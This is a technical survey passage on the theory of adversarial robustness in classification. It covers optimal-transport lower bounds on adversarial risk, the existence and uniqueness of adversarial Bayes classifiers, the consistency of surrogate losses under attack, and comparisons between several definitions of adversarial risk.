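The last row differs because, beyond ε = 1, the Bayes classifier does worse under attack than a constant classifier, as Pydi and Jog observe. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk therefore changes from a threshold to a constant. The constant classifier has a standard risk of 0.5, so there is now a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The transport formula gives 0.5 at both ε = 1 and ε = 1.5, so its value alone doesn't show this change.

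In 2022, Pydi and Jog extended Strassen's theorem to distributions with different total masses, which covers unequal classes. If label 0 is T times as common as label 1, the rarer class can be paired with any part of the common class's larger mass. The lowest risk is 1/(T + 1) times the largest share of the rarer class that can be paired within a distance of 2ε. In the earlier normal example with an 80–20 split, T is 4 and about 93% of the rarer class can be paired at ε = 0.5, so the lowest risk is 18.6%.

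### Equal value gaps with and without a trade-off

The transport cost can stay the same while a trade-off appears. In the six-point example, moving the class-1 input at 2.6 to 2.2 leaves the free pairs unchanged, so the lowest adversarial risk is still 1/3 and the lowest standard risk is still 0. But 1.8 and 2.2 are now 0.4 apart, so each lies in the other's ball, and a classifier that labels both correctly fails on both under attack. It also fails on 0 or 0.9, because their midpoint lies in both of their balls, so its adversarial risk is at least 1/2. Reaching 1/3 now requires mislabelling an unaltered input. The value gap is 1/3 in both versions, although only the second has a trade-off.

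The norm can make the same difference. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the transport problem for two balanced normal classes with a shared covariance and an adversary limited by any norm. When the adversary's norm matches the spread of the data, one linear classifier is optimal at every radius up to the point where the classes become indistinguishable. Otherwise the best classifier changes with ε. Suppose the inputs have one strong feature with mean ±1 and sixteen weak features with mean ±0.25, all independent with variance 1. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.25 can cancel all sixteen weak features and shrink the strong one to ±0.75. The results are these:

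| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, which uses all 17 features | 7.9% | 29.8% |
| Strong feature alone | 15.9% | 22.7% |

The lowest adversarial risk is Q(0.75) = 22.7%, so the second classifier is optimal under attack. Any other classifier with this adversarial risk must also predict from the sign of the strong feature, because the attacked classes differ only in that feature. Accuracy and robustness are therefore in strict trade-off here even though the classes are normal and balanced, which Dobriban and colleagues had shown to be impossible under ℓ2 attacks. The weak features help the Bayes classifier but are useless under attack, as in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues.

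### Four descriptions of the adversary

The formula treats the adversary as someone who rearranges probability mass, whereas constant-in-the-ball risk has an adversary who looks for the worst point near each input. Whether these are the same adversary is a mathematical question, and Pydi and Jog worked through it for four formulations:

- **Worst point in the ball.** This is constant-in-the-ball risk as defined earlier.
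- **Transport maps.** The adversary fixes one rule per label, which sends each input x to a point within ε of x.
- **Markov kernels.** The adversary may randomise, and draws the altered input from a distribution over the ball that depends on x and its label.
- **∞-Wasserstein sets.** The adversary replaces the distribution of each class with another one at an ∞-Wasserstein distance of at most ε. This means that some coupling of the old and new distributions moves no mass further than ε, apart from a set of probability zero.

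A deterministic rule is a special case of a randomised strategy, and every randomised strategy produces a new distribution within the allowed distance. The risk defined with transport maps is therefore at most the risk defined with Markov kernels, which is at most the risk defined with ∞-Wasserstein sets.

For the error rate of a two-class classifier, the worst-point, transport-map and ∞-Wasserstein risks are equal whenever the region where the classifier outputs 1 is a Borel set, as practically any explicitly described set is. The kernel risk lies between the map and Wasserstein risks, so it equals them too. For a general loss function, all four risks are equal if the loss at a point is never below the values it approaches from nearby points. The cross-entropy loss of a network with continuous outputs meets this condition. When the risks are equal, researchers can use whichever formulation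 suits a proof.

The equalities need proof because the worst-point risk may be undefined. Computing it requires the probability of the set of inputs within ε of a region A, and only measurable sets have probabilities. Pydi and Jog showed that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set A whose expansion by ε is not a Borel set. They fixed the definition by extending each distribution to a larger family of sets that includes all these expansions. In Euclidean space, the definition works for every Lebesgue measurable region. A network's decision regions are regular enough to avoid the problem, so the fix matters mainly for theorems about all classifiers. Pydi and Jog found that ignoring the issue had led to incorrect proofs of such theorems.

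Some authors avoid the problem by using closed expansions, which include every point whose distance from A is at most ε, even if no point of A is within ε of it. This can overstate the risk. Suppose a classifier answers 1 strictly between 0 and 1, a class-0 input sits at 1.5, and ε = 0.5. The adversary can move the input only as far as 1, which is outside that region, yet the closed expansion counts an error. If the classes have densities, such borderline inputs have probability zero and both versions give the same risk.

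The lowest achievable risk can be higher if the adversary has to keep only the average distance within ε, not the distance for each input. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly from 0 to 1, every class-1 input is at 0, and ε = 0.25. If the adversary can move each input by at most 0.25, only the class-0 inputs up to 0.5 can be confused with class 1, and the lowest risk is 1/4. If only the average distance is limited to 0.25, the adversary can halve every class-0 input and spread the class-1 inputs evenly from 0 to 0.5. The two classes then have the same distribution, so the lowest risk is 1/2.

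In all these versions, every input keeps the label it had before the attack, whatever the true label is at its new location. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, express this restriction with a transport cost that is infinite between classes, so the adversary cannot change the class proportions.

### The game between adversary and classifier

The ∞-Wasserstein version turns adversarial risk into a game like the one that Feige and colleagues studied. One player chooses a classifier, and the adversary chooses a pair of altered class distributions within the allowed distance. If the classifier is chosen first, the risk under best play is the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk. If the adversary moves first, the other player can respond with the Bayes classifier for the altered distributions, so the adversary looks for the pair with the highest Bayes risk. Moving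 second never hurts a player, so the risk when the adversary moves first is at most the risk when the classifier is chosen first.

Pydi and Jog proved that the two results are equal in any space with midpoints. For equally common classes, the optimal coupling shows why. The adversary moves both points of each coupled pair to their midpoint if they are within 2ε of each other, and leaves the other points where they are. No point moves further than ε, and the altered classes now coincide except on the pairs more than 2ε apart, so their total variation distance is at most D_ε. Even a classifier chosen with full knowledge of this attack has an error rate of at least ½[1 − D_ε]. In the six-point example, the adversary moves 0 and 0.9 to 0.45, and 1.8 and 2.6 to 2.2, so a classifier can only guess which class an input at 0.45 came from.

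In Euclidean space the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a classifier and a pair of altered distributions from which neither player gains by switching alone. For the two normal classes at ε = 0.5, the equilibrium consists of the threshold at 0 and the normal distributions with means −0.5 and +0.5. The adversary gains nothing from seeing the classifier first. Choosing at random among several classifiers doesn't help the other player either, because every classifier has at least the equilibrium error on the altered distributions.

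Dohmatob concludes from this that practitioners should train normally on adversarially altered data instead of running adversarial training on the original data. This advice needs a qualification, because although a classifier that is optimal in the equilibrium is a Bayes classifier for the altered data, not every Bayes classifier for the altered data is optimal in the equilibrium. In the six-point example, the altered data occupy only four locations, 0.45, 2.2, 5 and 9. A classifier can be optimal on those four and still give the wrong label at 5.1, which the adversary can reach from 5.

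### Lower bounds for image datasets

For a finite dataset with two classes of equal size, the transport problem is a matching problem. Two images from different classes can be matched if they are within 2ε of each other, and each image can be matched at most once. In the formula, 1 − D_ε is the share of images covered by the largest such matching.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed this lower bound on adversarial risk under the ℓ2 norm for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. They used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in each dataset, and compared the bound with the error of adversarially trained networks on the same task. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their error exceeded the bound, and the excess grew with the radius. Training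 failed to converge beyond ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 3.8 lets the adversary switch 14 pixels of a digit fully from black to white. The attack used to test the networks may have missed some errors, so the true excess is at least as large as measured.

Pydi and Jog made a similar calculation for classes 3 and 5 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using 5,000 images per class. For CIFAR-10, where the two classes are cats and dogs, the bound stayed at 0 for ℓ∞ radii up to 40/255, five times the 8/255 that the RobustBench leaderboard uses.

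A bound of 0 means that some classifier is right on every one of those images and throughout the ball around each, for example one that gives each point the label of the nearest image in the dataset. So the errors that adversarially trained networks make on these cats and dogs at 8/255 don't come from overlap between the balls. The bound does not show that a classifier could be equally robust on new photographs, because a larger sample would contain closer pairs, and the distribution behind it might have classes that meet. A positive bound is a limit that no training method can beat on those images. On average it is no higher than the lowest risk for the full distribution, because the classifier that is best for the full distribution is also a candidate on each sample.

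Pydi and Jog tried to approximate the data distribution more closely by replacing each image with a normal distribution centred on it, which is equivalent to adding random noise to the data, a common practice in training. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, the lower bound on adversarial risk is 0 for the images alone. It rises to 0.25 when the noise level is half the average distance between images of opposite classes. Because this figure depends on the chosen noise and describes heavily blurred data, it limits what training with such noise can achieve but is of little use for estimating the risk on the original images.

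An easier method uses W, the smallest average distance between paired points that any coupling achieves. The lowest risk is at least ½[1 − W/(2ε)]. For the two normal classes W is 2, so the bound is zero or negative at every radius up to 1, although the lowest risk at ε = 0.5 is actually 31%. According to Pydi and Jog, such bounds are often too loose for practical use.

Dohmatob, drawing on earlier work on the same matching problem, notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the lowest adversarial risk accurately can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. Kim and Kwon proved central limit theorems for the estimate in September 2026. Under their conditions, the lowest adversarial risk on a sample is approximately normally distributed around its own average. A confidence interval built on this result covers that average, which may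 still lie below the true value. A second theorem gives a distribution centred on the true value, but only for the risk after the data have been smoothed. Kim and Kwon also proved that the best robust classifier and the best attack computed from a sample converge to those of the distribution as the sample grows.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the lowest risk can't always be found by considering inputs in pairs. In one example, three equally common classes each have a single input, placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, and the adversary uses the ℓ2 norm. The centre of the triangle is 0.577 from each corner. At ε = 0.55, the balls of radius ε around any two corners overlap, but no point lies in all three. A classifier that assigns one label to each point can be correct throughout the ball around at most one corner, so its risk is at least 2/3.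 A classifier that answers at random, splitting evenly between the two possible labels wherever two balls overlap, gives each corner its correct label with probability at least 1/2, so its risk is 1/2. At ε = 0.6, the adversary can move all three inputs to the centre, and the lowest risk is 2/3 even with random answers.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, give the general formula, which earlier work had established for classifiers that may randomize their predictions. The classifier's best response at each location is to predict the class with the most mass there, so its accuracy is the sum of these largest masses. The adversary moves each class's mass to make that sum as small as possible, and the minimum is the highest achievable accuracy under attack. In the triangle at ε = 0.55,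 the adversary sends half of each class's mass to each of the two neighbouring midpoints. Each midpoint then holds 1/6 from each of two classes, so the highest achievable accuracy is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

The exact calculation has to consider every group of images from different classes whose balls share a point. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, there are 45 million pairs and 120 billion triples to check. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, found that the larger groups can be left out harmlessly, and they tested the resulting algorithms on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Leaving groups out always gives a valid lower bound, since it only weakens the adversary, but the bound may be loose. For the triangle at ε = 0.6, checking only pairs would give 1/2 instead of 2/3.

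García Trillos and García Trillos also extended the formula to other losses, above all cross-entropy, which most networks minimise in training. The cross-entropy loss is −log v when the classifier gives the correct label probability v. If two equally common inputs with opposite labels lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to their midpoint, where the classifier does best by giving each label probability 1/2, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. In experiments on simple practical problems, the researchers obtained tighter lower bounds on the cross-entropy loss under attack than the error-rate formula provides.

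## The adversarial Bayes classifier and how far it departs from the Bayes classifier

The transport formula gives the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, but not the ordinary accuracy of the classifier that reaches it. That classifier is the adversarial Bayes classifier, meaning any classifier whose constant-in-the-ball risk is the lowest possible. For two classes, let A be the region where a classifier answers 1, Aᶜ the rest of the input space, and A^ε the set of points within ε of A. The adversary succeeds on an input with label 0 if it lies within ε of A, and on an input with label 1 if it lies within ε of Aᶜ, so

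R_ε(A) = Pr[y = 0 and x ∈ A^ε] + Pr[y = 1 and x ∈ (Aᶜ)^ε].

An adversarial Bayes classifier is a region A that makes this sum as small as possible.

### Why the best label depends on the neighbours

A Bayes classifier can choose its label at each input separately, because the label at x affects only the loss at x. Under attack, the label at x affects the loss at every input within ε of x, so choosing the most probable label at x may not minimize adversarial risk.

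Dobriban and colleagues show this with three normally distributed classes of variance 1, centred on −μ, 0 and μ, which make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. With μ = 1, the Bayes classifier assigns the interval from −0.35 to 0.35 to the middle class and has a standard risk of 39.8%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class and puts a single boundary at 0 has a standard risk of 41.1%. At ε = 0.2 the order reverses, with an adversarial risk of 49.3% for the Bayes classifier and 44.8% for the simpler one. The middle class is still the most probable at 0, but predicting it gives the adversary two boundaries to exploit instead of one.

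Suppose a classifier labels x as 1, but every ball of radius ε that contains x also contains a point labelled 0. The adversary can then already cause an error on every class-1 input within ε of x. Relabelling x as 0 therefore adds no errors on class 1 under attack and may remove some on class 0. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, use this argument to show that there is an adversarial Bayes classifier for which every point lies in at least one ball of radius ε with a single label. They call this property pseudo-certifiable robustness. Ordinary certified robustness requires a single label throughout the ball centred on the point, which is impossible for points within ε of the decision boundary.

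The most robust classifier therefore need not have details smaller than the ball. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for one-dimensional inputs with a density, there is always an adversarial Bayes classifier that divides the line into intervals longer than 2ε. If the inputs also fill a single interval and no label is certain anywhere, the number of regions never increases as ε grows.

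### Does a best classifier exist?

A Bayes classifier can be constructed point by point, which proves that one exists. There is no such construction for an adversarial Bayes classifier, so its existence needs a separate proof.

Three groups found such a proof by different methods, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) recount in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri proved existence for balls that include their edge, under any norm on Euclidean space. Their extended version corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the conference paper. Pydi and Jog obtained existence from the game between classifier and adversary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, used balls without their edge, which makes it easier to define the risk for every region.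 They rewrote it as

R_ε(A) = R(A) + ε · Per_ε(A).

Here ε · Per_ε(A) is the boundary error, and the authors call Per_ε(A) a nonlocal perimeter. The name fits because the adversary can exploit a strip of width ε on each side of the boundary, and when ε is small, the probability in those strips is roughly ε times the boundary's length, weighted by the density of inputs along it. Adversarial risk is thus ordinary risk plus a penalty for boundary length. Mathematicians have long studied problems of this kind, for example in image processing, and their techniques carry over to adversarial risk.

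### More than one best classifier

Adversarial Bayes classifiers all have the same adversarial risk, but their standard risks may differ, unlike those of ordinary Bayes classifiers. The loss of accuracy can therefore depend on which adversarial Bayes classifier a training method finds.

Without an adversary, two classifiers that differ only on a set of probability zero have equal risk, so they are treated as the same. Under attack, their risks can differ, because relabelling one point can expose every input in the ball around it to misclassification. Frank therefore calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers, with regions A₁ and A₂, equivalent up to degeneracy if every region between the intersection and union of A₁ and A₂ also attains the lowest adversarial risk. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

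One of Frank's examples shows that classifiers can differ without differing in adversarial risk. Class 0 makes up 10% of the inputs, spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, and class 1 fills the rest of the interval from −1 to 1 evenly. At ε = 0.15, a classifier that always answers 1 has the lowest possible adversarial risk, 10%. Answering 0 on any part of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 gives the same risk, because the adversary can't move class-1 inputs that far in and can still move every class-0 input to a point where the answer is 1. All these classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy, but their standard risks range from 10% down to 6%.

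In another of Frank's examples, the adversarial Bayes classifiers are not equivalent. Inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and label 1 has probability 25% to the left of 0 and 75% to the right. The only Bayes classifier predicts 1 to the right of 0. At ε = 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 has the same adversarial risk, 40%, which is the lowest possible. Within this range, moving the threshold to the right makes class-1 inputs vulnerable to attack at the same rate as it protects class-0 inputs. The standard risk rises from 25% at a threshold of 0 to 30% at −0.2 or 0.2.

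A region between two of these thresholds can have a higher adversarial risk than any of them. For example, a classifier that predicts 1 to the right of 0.2, and also at the single point 0, has an adversarial risk of 47.5%. The adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique at any positive radius, although the Bayes classifier is. There is no trade-off at ε = 0.2, since the threshold at 0 minimises both risks, but a method that minimises only the adversarial risk may still lose five percentage points of accuracy.

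Frank also showed that, if the inputs have a density, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack gives zero probability to points where the two labels are equally likely. For two balanced normal classes centred on −1 and +1, the best attack at ε = 0.5 makes the labels equally likely only at 0, so the classifier is unique. When ε ≥ 1, the adversary can make the classes indistinguishable, and the classifier is no longer unique.

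### Unequal classes: a boundary that has to move

In the earlier example of two normal classes with variance 1 and an 80–20 split, every minimiser of the adversarial risk is less accurate than the Bayes classifier. Here class 1, centred on +1, is the rarer class, and class 0, centred on −1, is the more common one. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the two class densities, each multiplied by the share of its class. The Bayes classifier answers 1 above the point where f₁ = f₀, which is about 0.69.

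At ε = 0.5, a classifier with threshold t fails on class-1 inputs below t + ε and on class-0 inputs above t − ε. Raising t slightly exposes class-1 inputs near t + ε and rescues class-0 inputs near t − ε. With t at 0.69, the class-0 inputs at 0.19 are exactly twice as dense as the class-1 inputs at 1.19, so raising the threshold helps. The gain stops where

f₁(t + ε) = f₀(t − ε).

Frank proved that in one dimension every boundary point of an adversarial Bayes classifier with regions longer than 2ε must satisfy a condition of this form, provided the densities are continuous. Here the condition is

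0.2 · exp(−(t + ε − 1)²/2) = 0.8 · exp(−(t − ε + 1)²/2).

Taking logarithms gives 2t(1 − ε) = ln 4, so t = ln 4 / (2(1 − ε)). At ε = 0, t is the Bayes threshold, and at ε = 0.5 it is 1.39.

| ε | Best threshold under attack | Its standard risk | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 11.6% | 15.1% | 15.5% |
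| 0.5 | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.77 | 19.2% | 20.0% | 27.2% |

As ε approaches 1, the threshold goes to infinity and the classifier ends up always answering 0, with both risks at 20%.

For two normal classes with the same covariance and opposite means, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves a formula for the best classifier under attack, among all classifiers and not only linear ones. For any number of features, this classifier takes a weighted sum of the features and adds the constant ½ ln(π₊/π₋), where π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the two classes. The attack radius ε affects the weights but not the constant. With one feature, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 at ε = 0.5 while the constant stays at −0.69, which again puts the threshold at 1.39. The attack weakens the evidence in the input but doesn't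 change the class proportions, so the best classifier relies more on the proportions.

At ε = 0.5, the more robust classifier does worse than the Bayes classifier on class 1, the rare class. It mislabels 65% of unaltered class-1 inputs, compared with 38% for the Bayes classifier, and 0.9% of unaltered class-0 inputs, compared with 4.5%. Even under attack, its error rate on class 1 is 81%, compared with 58%, so few doctors would call it more robust if class 1 were a rare disease. Its overall risk under attack is lower only because of the common class, where its error rate is 3% instead of 12%.

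The threshold moves smoothly with ε in this example, but it can also jump. Frank describes a distribution between −1 and 1 in which class 1 makes up two thirds of the inputs and becomes steadily rarer from left to right, while class 0 becomes steadily more common. For small ε, the adversarial Bayes classifier predicts class 1 below (1 + ε)/3. At ε ≈ 0.22, always predicting class 1 becomes equally good, and at larger ε it is better. As ε passes this value, the standard risk of the adversarial Bayes classifier jumps from 22.4% to 33.3%, while the lowest adversarial risk barely changes. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique except at this radius. Dobriban and colleagues found similar jumps with three normal classes.

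### How far the boundary moves when ε is small

Frank noticed that in most one-dimensional examples the boundary of the adversarial Bayes classifier lies within ε of the Bayes boundary, and proved this for some families of distributions. In other cases the boundary can move farther than ε. In the unequal example, it moves by 0.69 at ε = 0.5, and the shift stays below ε only for ε up to about 0.31.

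Morris and colleagues studied how far the adversarial Bayes classifier moves from the Bayes classifier in any number of dimensions as ε shrinks. They used what they call geometric accuracy, the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' decision regions within a bounded part of the input space. This is the largest distance from any point of one region to the nearest point of the other. Because it measures distance rather than the share of mislabelled inputs, a thin sliver of one region that extends far from the other makes it large even if few inputs fall there.

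Their bound is of order √ε for a Bayes boundary with corners and ε for a smooth one. It assumes that the densities are continuous, that inputs can occur everywhere, and that the Bayes classifier is unique. It also assumes that the gap between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, which excludes wide zones where the labels are nearly tied. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, the earlier bound is 0.96 for ε = 0.01 and d = 100, while √ε is 0.1.

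The square root comes from corners. Suppose the Bayes region has a right-angled corner and a classifier cuts off its tip at a scale r. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces boundary error by about εr. The classifier mislabels an area of about r², where the two densities differ by about r, so ordinary risk rises by about r³. The two changes balance when r is about √ε. The gain is smaller at a smooth boundary. Shrinking a disc of radius 1 by a small distance s reduces boundary error by about 2πεs and, if the densities differ by exactly the distance to the edge, raises ordinary risk by about πs², so the best s is about ε.

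The loss of ordinary accuracy is smaller than these distances suggest, because the labels are nearly tied close to the Bayes boundary. If a smooth boundary shifts by a distance of order ε, the standard risk rises by only order ε². In the unequal example, halving ε from 0.25 to 0.125 reduces the loss from 0.36 to 0.07 percentage points. The value gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to ε, so a small adversary raises the lowest achievable risk noticeably but reduces ordinary accuracy very little.

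Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. For a smooth boundary it needs roughly ε^(−2d) samples, which is 10²⁰ for ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions. The theorem describes the classifier that unlimited data would yield, and gives little indication of how close a network trained on 50,000 photographs comes to it.

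If the labels tie over a whole region, there are many Bayes classifiers, because the boundary can run anywhere through that region without changing accuracy. Bungert and Stinson (2022) showed in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that, under some further conditions, adversarial Bayes classifiers converge to a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter as ε shrinks to zero. If the densities are continuous, each stretch of boundary counts toward the perimeter in proportion to the density of inputs there. On a line, the boundary therefore lies at the tied point where inputs are rarest. In a plane with evenly spread inputs, it follows the shortest path through the tied region. In this limit, the adversary affects which Bayes classifier is selected but does not reduce accuracy.

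The cost can be much larger if the labels are nearly tied at many inputs, which the theorem of Morris and colleagues excludes. Zhang, Peng and Yang worked out the worst case in terms of the smoothness β of the label probabilities and the exponent α, which is small when near-ties are common. When αβ is below 1, the worst value gap is of order

ε^(β(1+α)/(1+β)).

When αβ is above 1, the gap is proportional to ε. With β = 1 and constants ignored, a radius of ε = 0.01 gives a gap of about 1% at α = 1 and about 8% at α = 0.1. If the label probabilities are smoother in some directions than in others, the exponent depends only on the least smooth direction. Extra smoothness in the other directions makes the classifier easier to learn but does not lower the order of the gap.

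Accuracy and robustness begin to conflict at small radii. With one-dimensional inputs, β = 1 and α below 1, no method can achieve the best worst-case rates for both standard and adversarial risk once ε is well above n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training samples. For a million samples, n^(−2/3) is 0.0001.

### What training with a smooth loss finds

In practice, training a network minimises a surrogate loss φ instead of the error rate. The network gives each input a score s and predicts 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is φ(s) for inputs with label 1 and φ(−s) for inputs with label 0. The logistic loss, φ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)), is the two-class form of cross-entropy. In adversarial training, the loss for an input is the largest loss at any point in its ball. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this adversarial loss has a minimiser too, if scores may be infinite. They also showed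 that certain attacks are the strongest possible against every minimiser at once, which may explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

A loss is consistent if driving it toward its minimum also drives the error rate toward its minimum. Without an adversary, any convex loss with a negative slope at 0 is consistent, including the logistic loss. Under attack, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) recounts a counterexample by Meunier and colleagues. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε around the origin, so the lowest possible error rate is 50%, with or without an adversary. The classifier gives every point a score of 1/n except the origin, which gets −1/n. As n grows, the adversarial logistic loss approaches log 2, its lowest possible value. But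 the error rate stays at 100%, because the adversary can move any input either to the origin or to a point with a positive score.

The problem arises where the two labels are equally probable. The average of a convex loss is lowest there at a score of 0, so tiny fluctuations decide the sign. Without an adversary this is harmless, since either answer is wrong half the time, but an adversary can search the ball for a point with whichever sign it needs. A loss avoids this problem for every distribution exactly when, for equally probable labels, some nonzero score gives a lower average loss than a score of 0. The ramp loss, which is 1 up to s = 0, falls linearly to 0 at s = ρ, and stays 0 after that, meets this condition because its average for equally probable labels is 1 at a score of 0 and ½ at a score of ρ.

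Convex losses still work for many distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for inputs that have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For the balanced normal classes centred on −1 and +1, logistic training therefore leads to the lowest adversarial risk when ε is below 1, but this is not guaranteed when ε is 1 or more. In the example with label probabilities of 25% and 75%, it is not guaranteed at any positive radius.

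Consistency describes only the limit, which a training run never reaches. Frank's 2025 paper bounds a classifier's excess adversarial risk by its excess adversarial loss. The bound is simplest when the lowest possible adversarial risk is 0. Whenever the adversary causes an error, some point in the ball has a score that is 0 or has the wrong sign, so the adversarial loss on that input is at least φ(0). The adversarial risk is therefore at most the average adversarial loss divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) is log 2, so an average adversarial loss of 0.01 guarantees an adversarial risk of at most about 1.4%.

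If the labels are noisy, a similar bound holds as long as the best attack leaves every label probability at a distance of at least some a > 0 from ½. The multiplier is then

2.62 / (φ(0) − C(½ − a)),

where C(p) is the lowest average loss at an input whose label 1 has probability p. Suppose the inputs fill two separate intervals, with label probabilities of 25% and 75%, and the gap between the intervals is at least 2ε. Then a is ¼, and the multiplier is about 20 for the logistic loss. An excess loss of 0.001 guarantees an adversarial risk within two percentage points of the lowest. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), the multiplier is about 5.

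As a approaches 0, the multiplier for a convex loss grows without limit. Frank also gives a bound for distributions where near-ties occur but exact ties have probability zero. This bound weakens as the best attack creates more near-ties. For two balanced normal classes whose means are close together, it weakens as ε approaches half the distance between the means and fails when ε equals that value. It is still an open question whether any of these bounds is the best possible.

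All these guarantees assume that training can choose any function, but a network of fixed size can represent only some functions. Awasthi and colleagues point to experiments with a restricted family of models, none of which had zero adversarial risk. In these experiments, several surrogate losses did not lead to the lowest adversarial risk within the family.

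## Error-region risk: the perturbed point is judged by its own true label

Constant-in-the-ball risk can penalise the true labelling itself, and error-region risk cannot. For a classifier h and a target function c, Diochnos and colleagues define error-region risk as

ER_ε(h) = Pr[h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ in B(x, ε)].

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the name exact-in-the-ball risk, which reflects the requirement that h match c exactly throughout the ball. The error region E is the set of inputs where h and c disagree. The adversary succeeds on x exactly when some point of E lies within ε of x, so the risk is the probability of E^ε, the set of points within ε of E. At ε = 0 this is the standard risk.

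If h = c, then E is empty, so the target function has a standard risk of 0 and an error-region risk of 0 for every distribution, norm and radius. Because it minimises both risks, there is no value gap and no trade-off over the set of all classifiers. On the striped interval, for example, the classifier that follows the stripes has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% but an error-region risk of 0.

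This argument applies only to the target classifier. Any other classifier has a non-empty error region, and its risk depends on how much of the data lies near that region.

### Comparison with constant-in-the-ball risk

The two risks can rank a pair of classifiers in opposite order. Suppose again that the true label is the conjunction of three selected bits, all strings are equally likely, and an adversary can flip one bit. The classifier that always answers 0 is wrong on the 12.5% of strings whose selected bits are all 1. Under error-region risk, the adversary also succeeds on the 37.5% of strings with exactly one selected bit at 0, because flipping that bit changes the true label to 1 and the classifier still answers 0.

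| Classifier | Standard risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true conjunction | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

Either risk can be larger than the other, even for classifiers that make no mistakes on unaltered data. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 4, equally common, and ε = 1. The true label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 at or above it. A classifier with its threshold at 2 is right on both inputs and constant on the ball around each, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0. But the adversary can move the input 0 to 0.75, where the true label is 1 and the classifier predicts 0, so its error-region risk is 1/2. The target function has error-region risk 0 and constant-in-the-ball risk 1/2, because its label changes within the ball around 0.

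The threshold at 2 is stable in places where its prediction should change. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, point out that robust accuracy as researchers usually compute it measures stability, not correctness. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if it stays within the input domain, leaves the true label unchanged and makes the classifier wrong. By this definition, neither the target function nor the threshold at 2 has any adversarial perturbations, because the threshold's mistakes within the adversary's reach all lie where the true label has changed. Error-region risk does count those mistakes, so it is the stricter definition.

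The difference grows with the radius. Once the ball covers the whole input space, a constant function minimizes constant-in-the-ball risk, but only the target function minimizes error-region risk, as Gourdeau notes. Any other classifier misclassifies some point, and the adversary can reach that point from every input.

### Prediction-change risk and when the three definitions agree

Prediction-change risk ignores the true label. A constant classifier always has a prediction-change risk of 0, so the minimum is 0 for every distribution. A classifier that minimises both this risk and the standard risk must therefore be a Bayes classifier that keeps one label throughout the ball around almost every input. The margin condition is that such a classifier exists, so there is a trade-off exactly when the condition fails. The two balanced normal classes centred on −1 and +1 fail it at ε = 0.5. Their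 Bayes classifier also minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk, but 24% of inputs lie within 0.5 of its boundary, so its prediction-change risk is 24%, and no equally accurate classifier has a lower one.

All three definitions agree under two assumptions that Diochnos and colleagues give, that the classifier is right on every unaltered input (initial correctness) and that no perturbation changes the true label (truth proximity). Truth proximity alone makes the error-region and constant-in-the-ball risks equal, even if h makes mistakes, and initial correctness alone makes the prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball risks equal.

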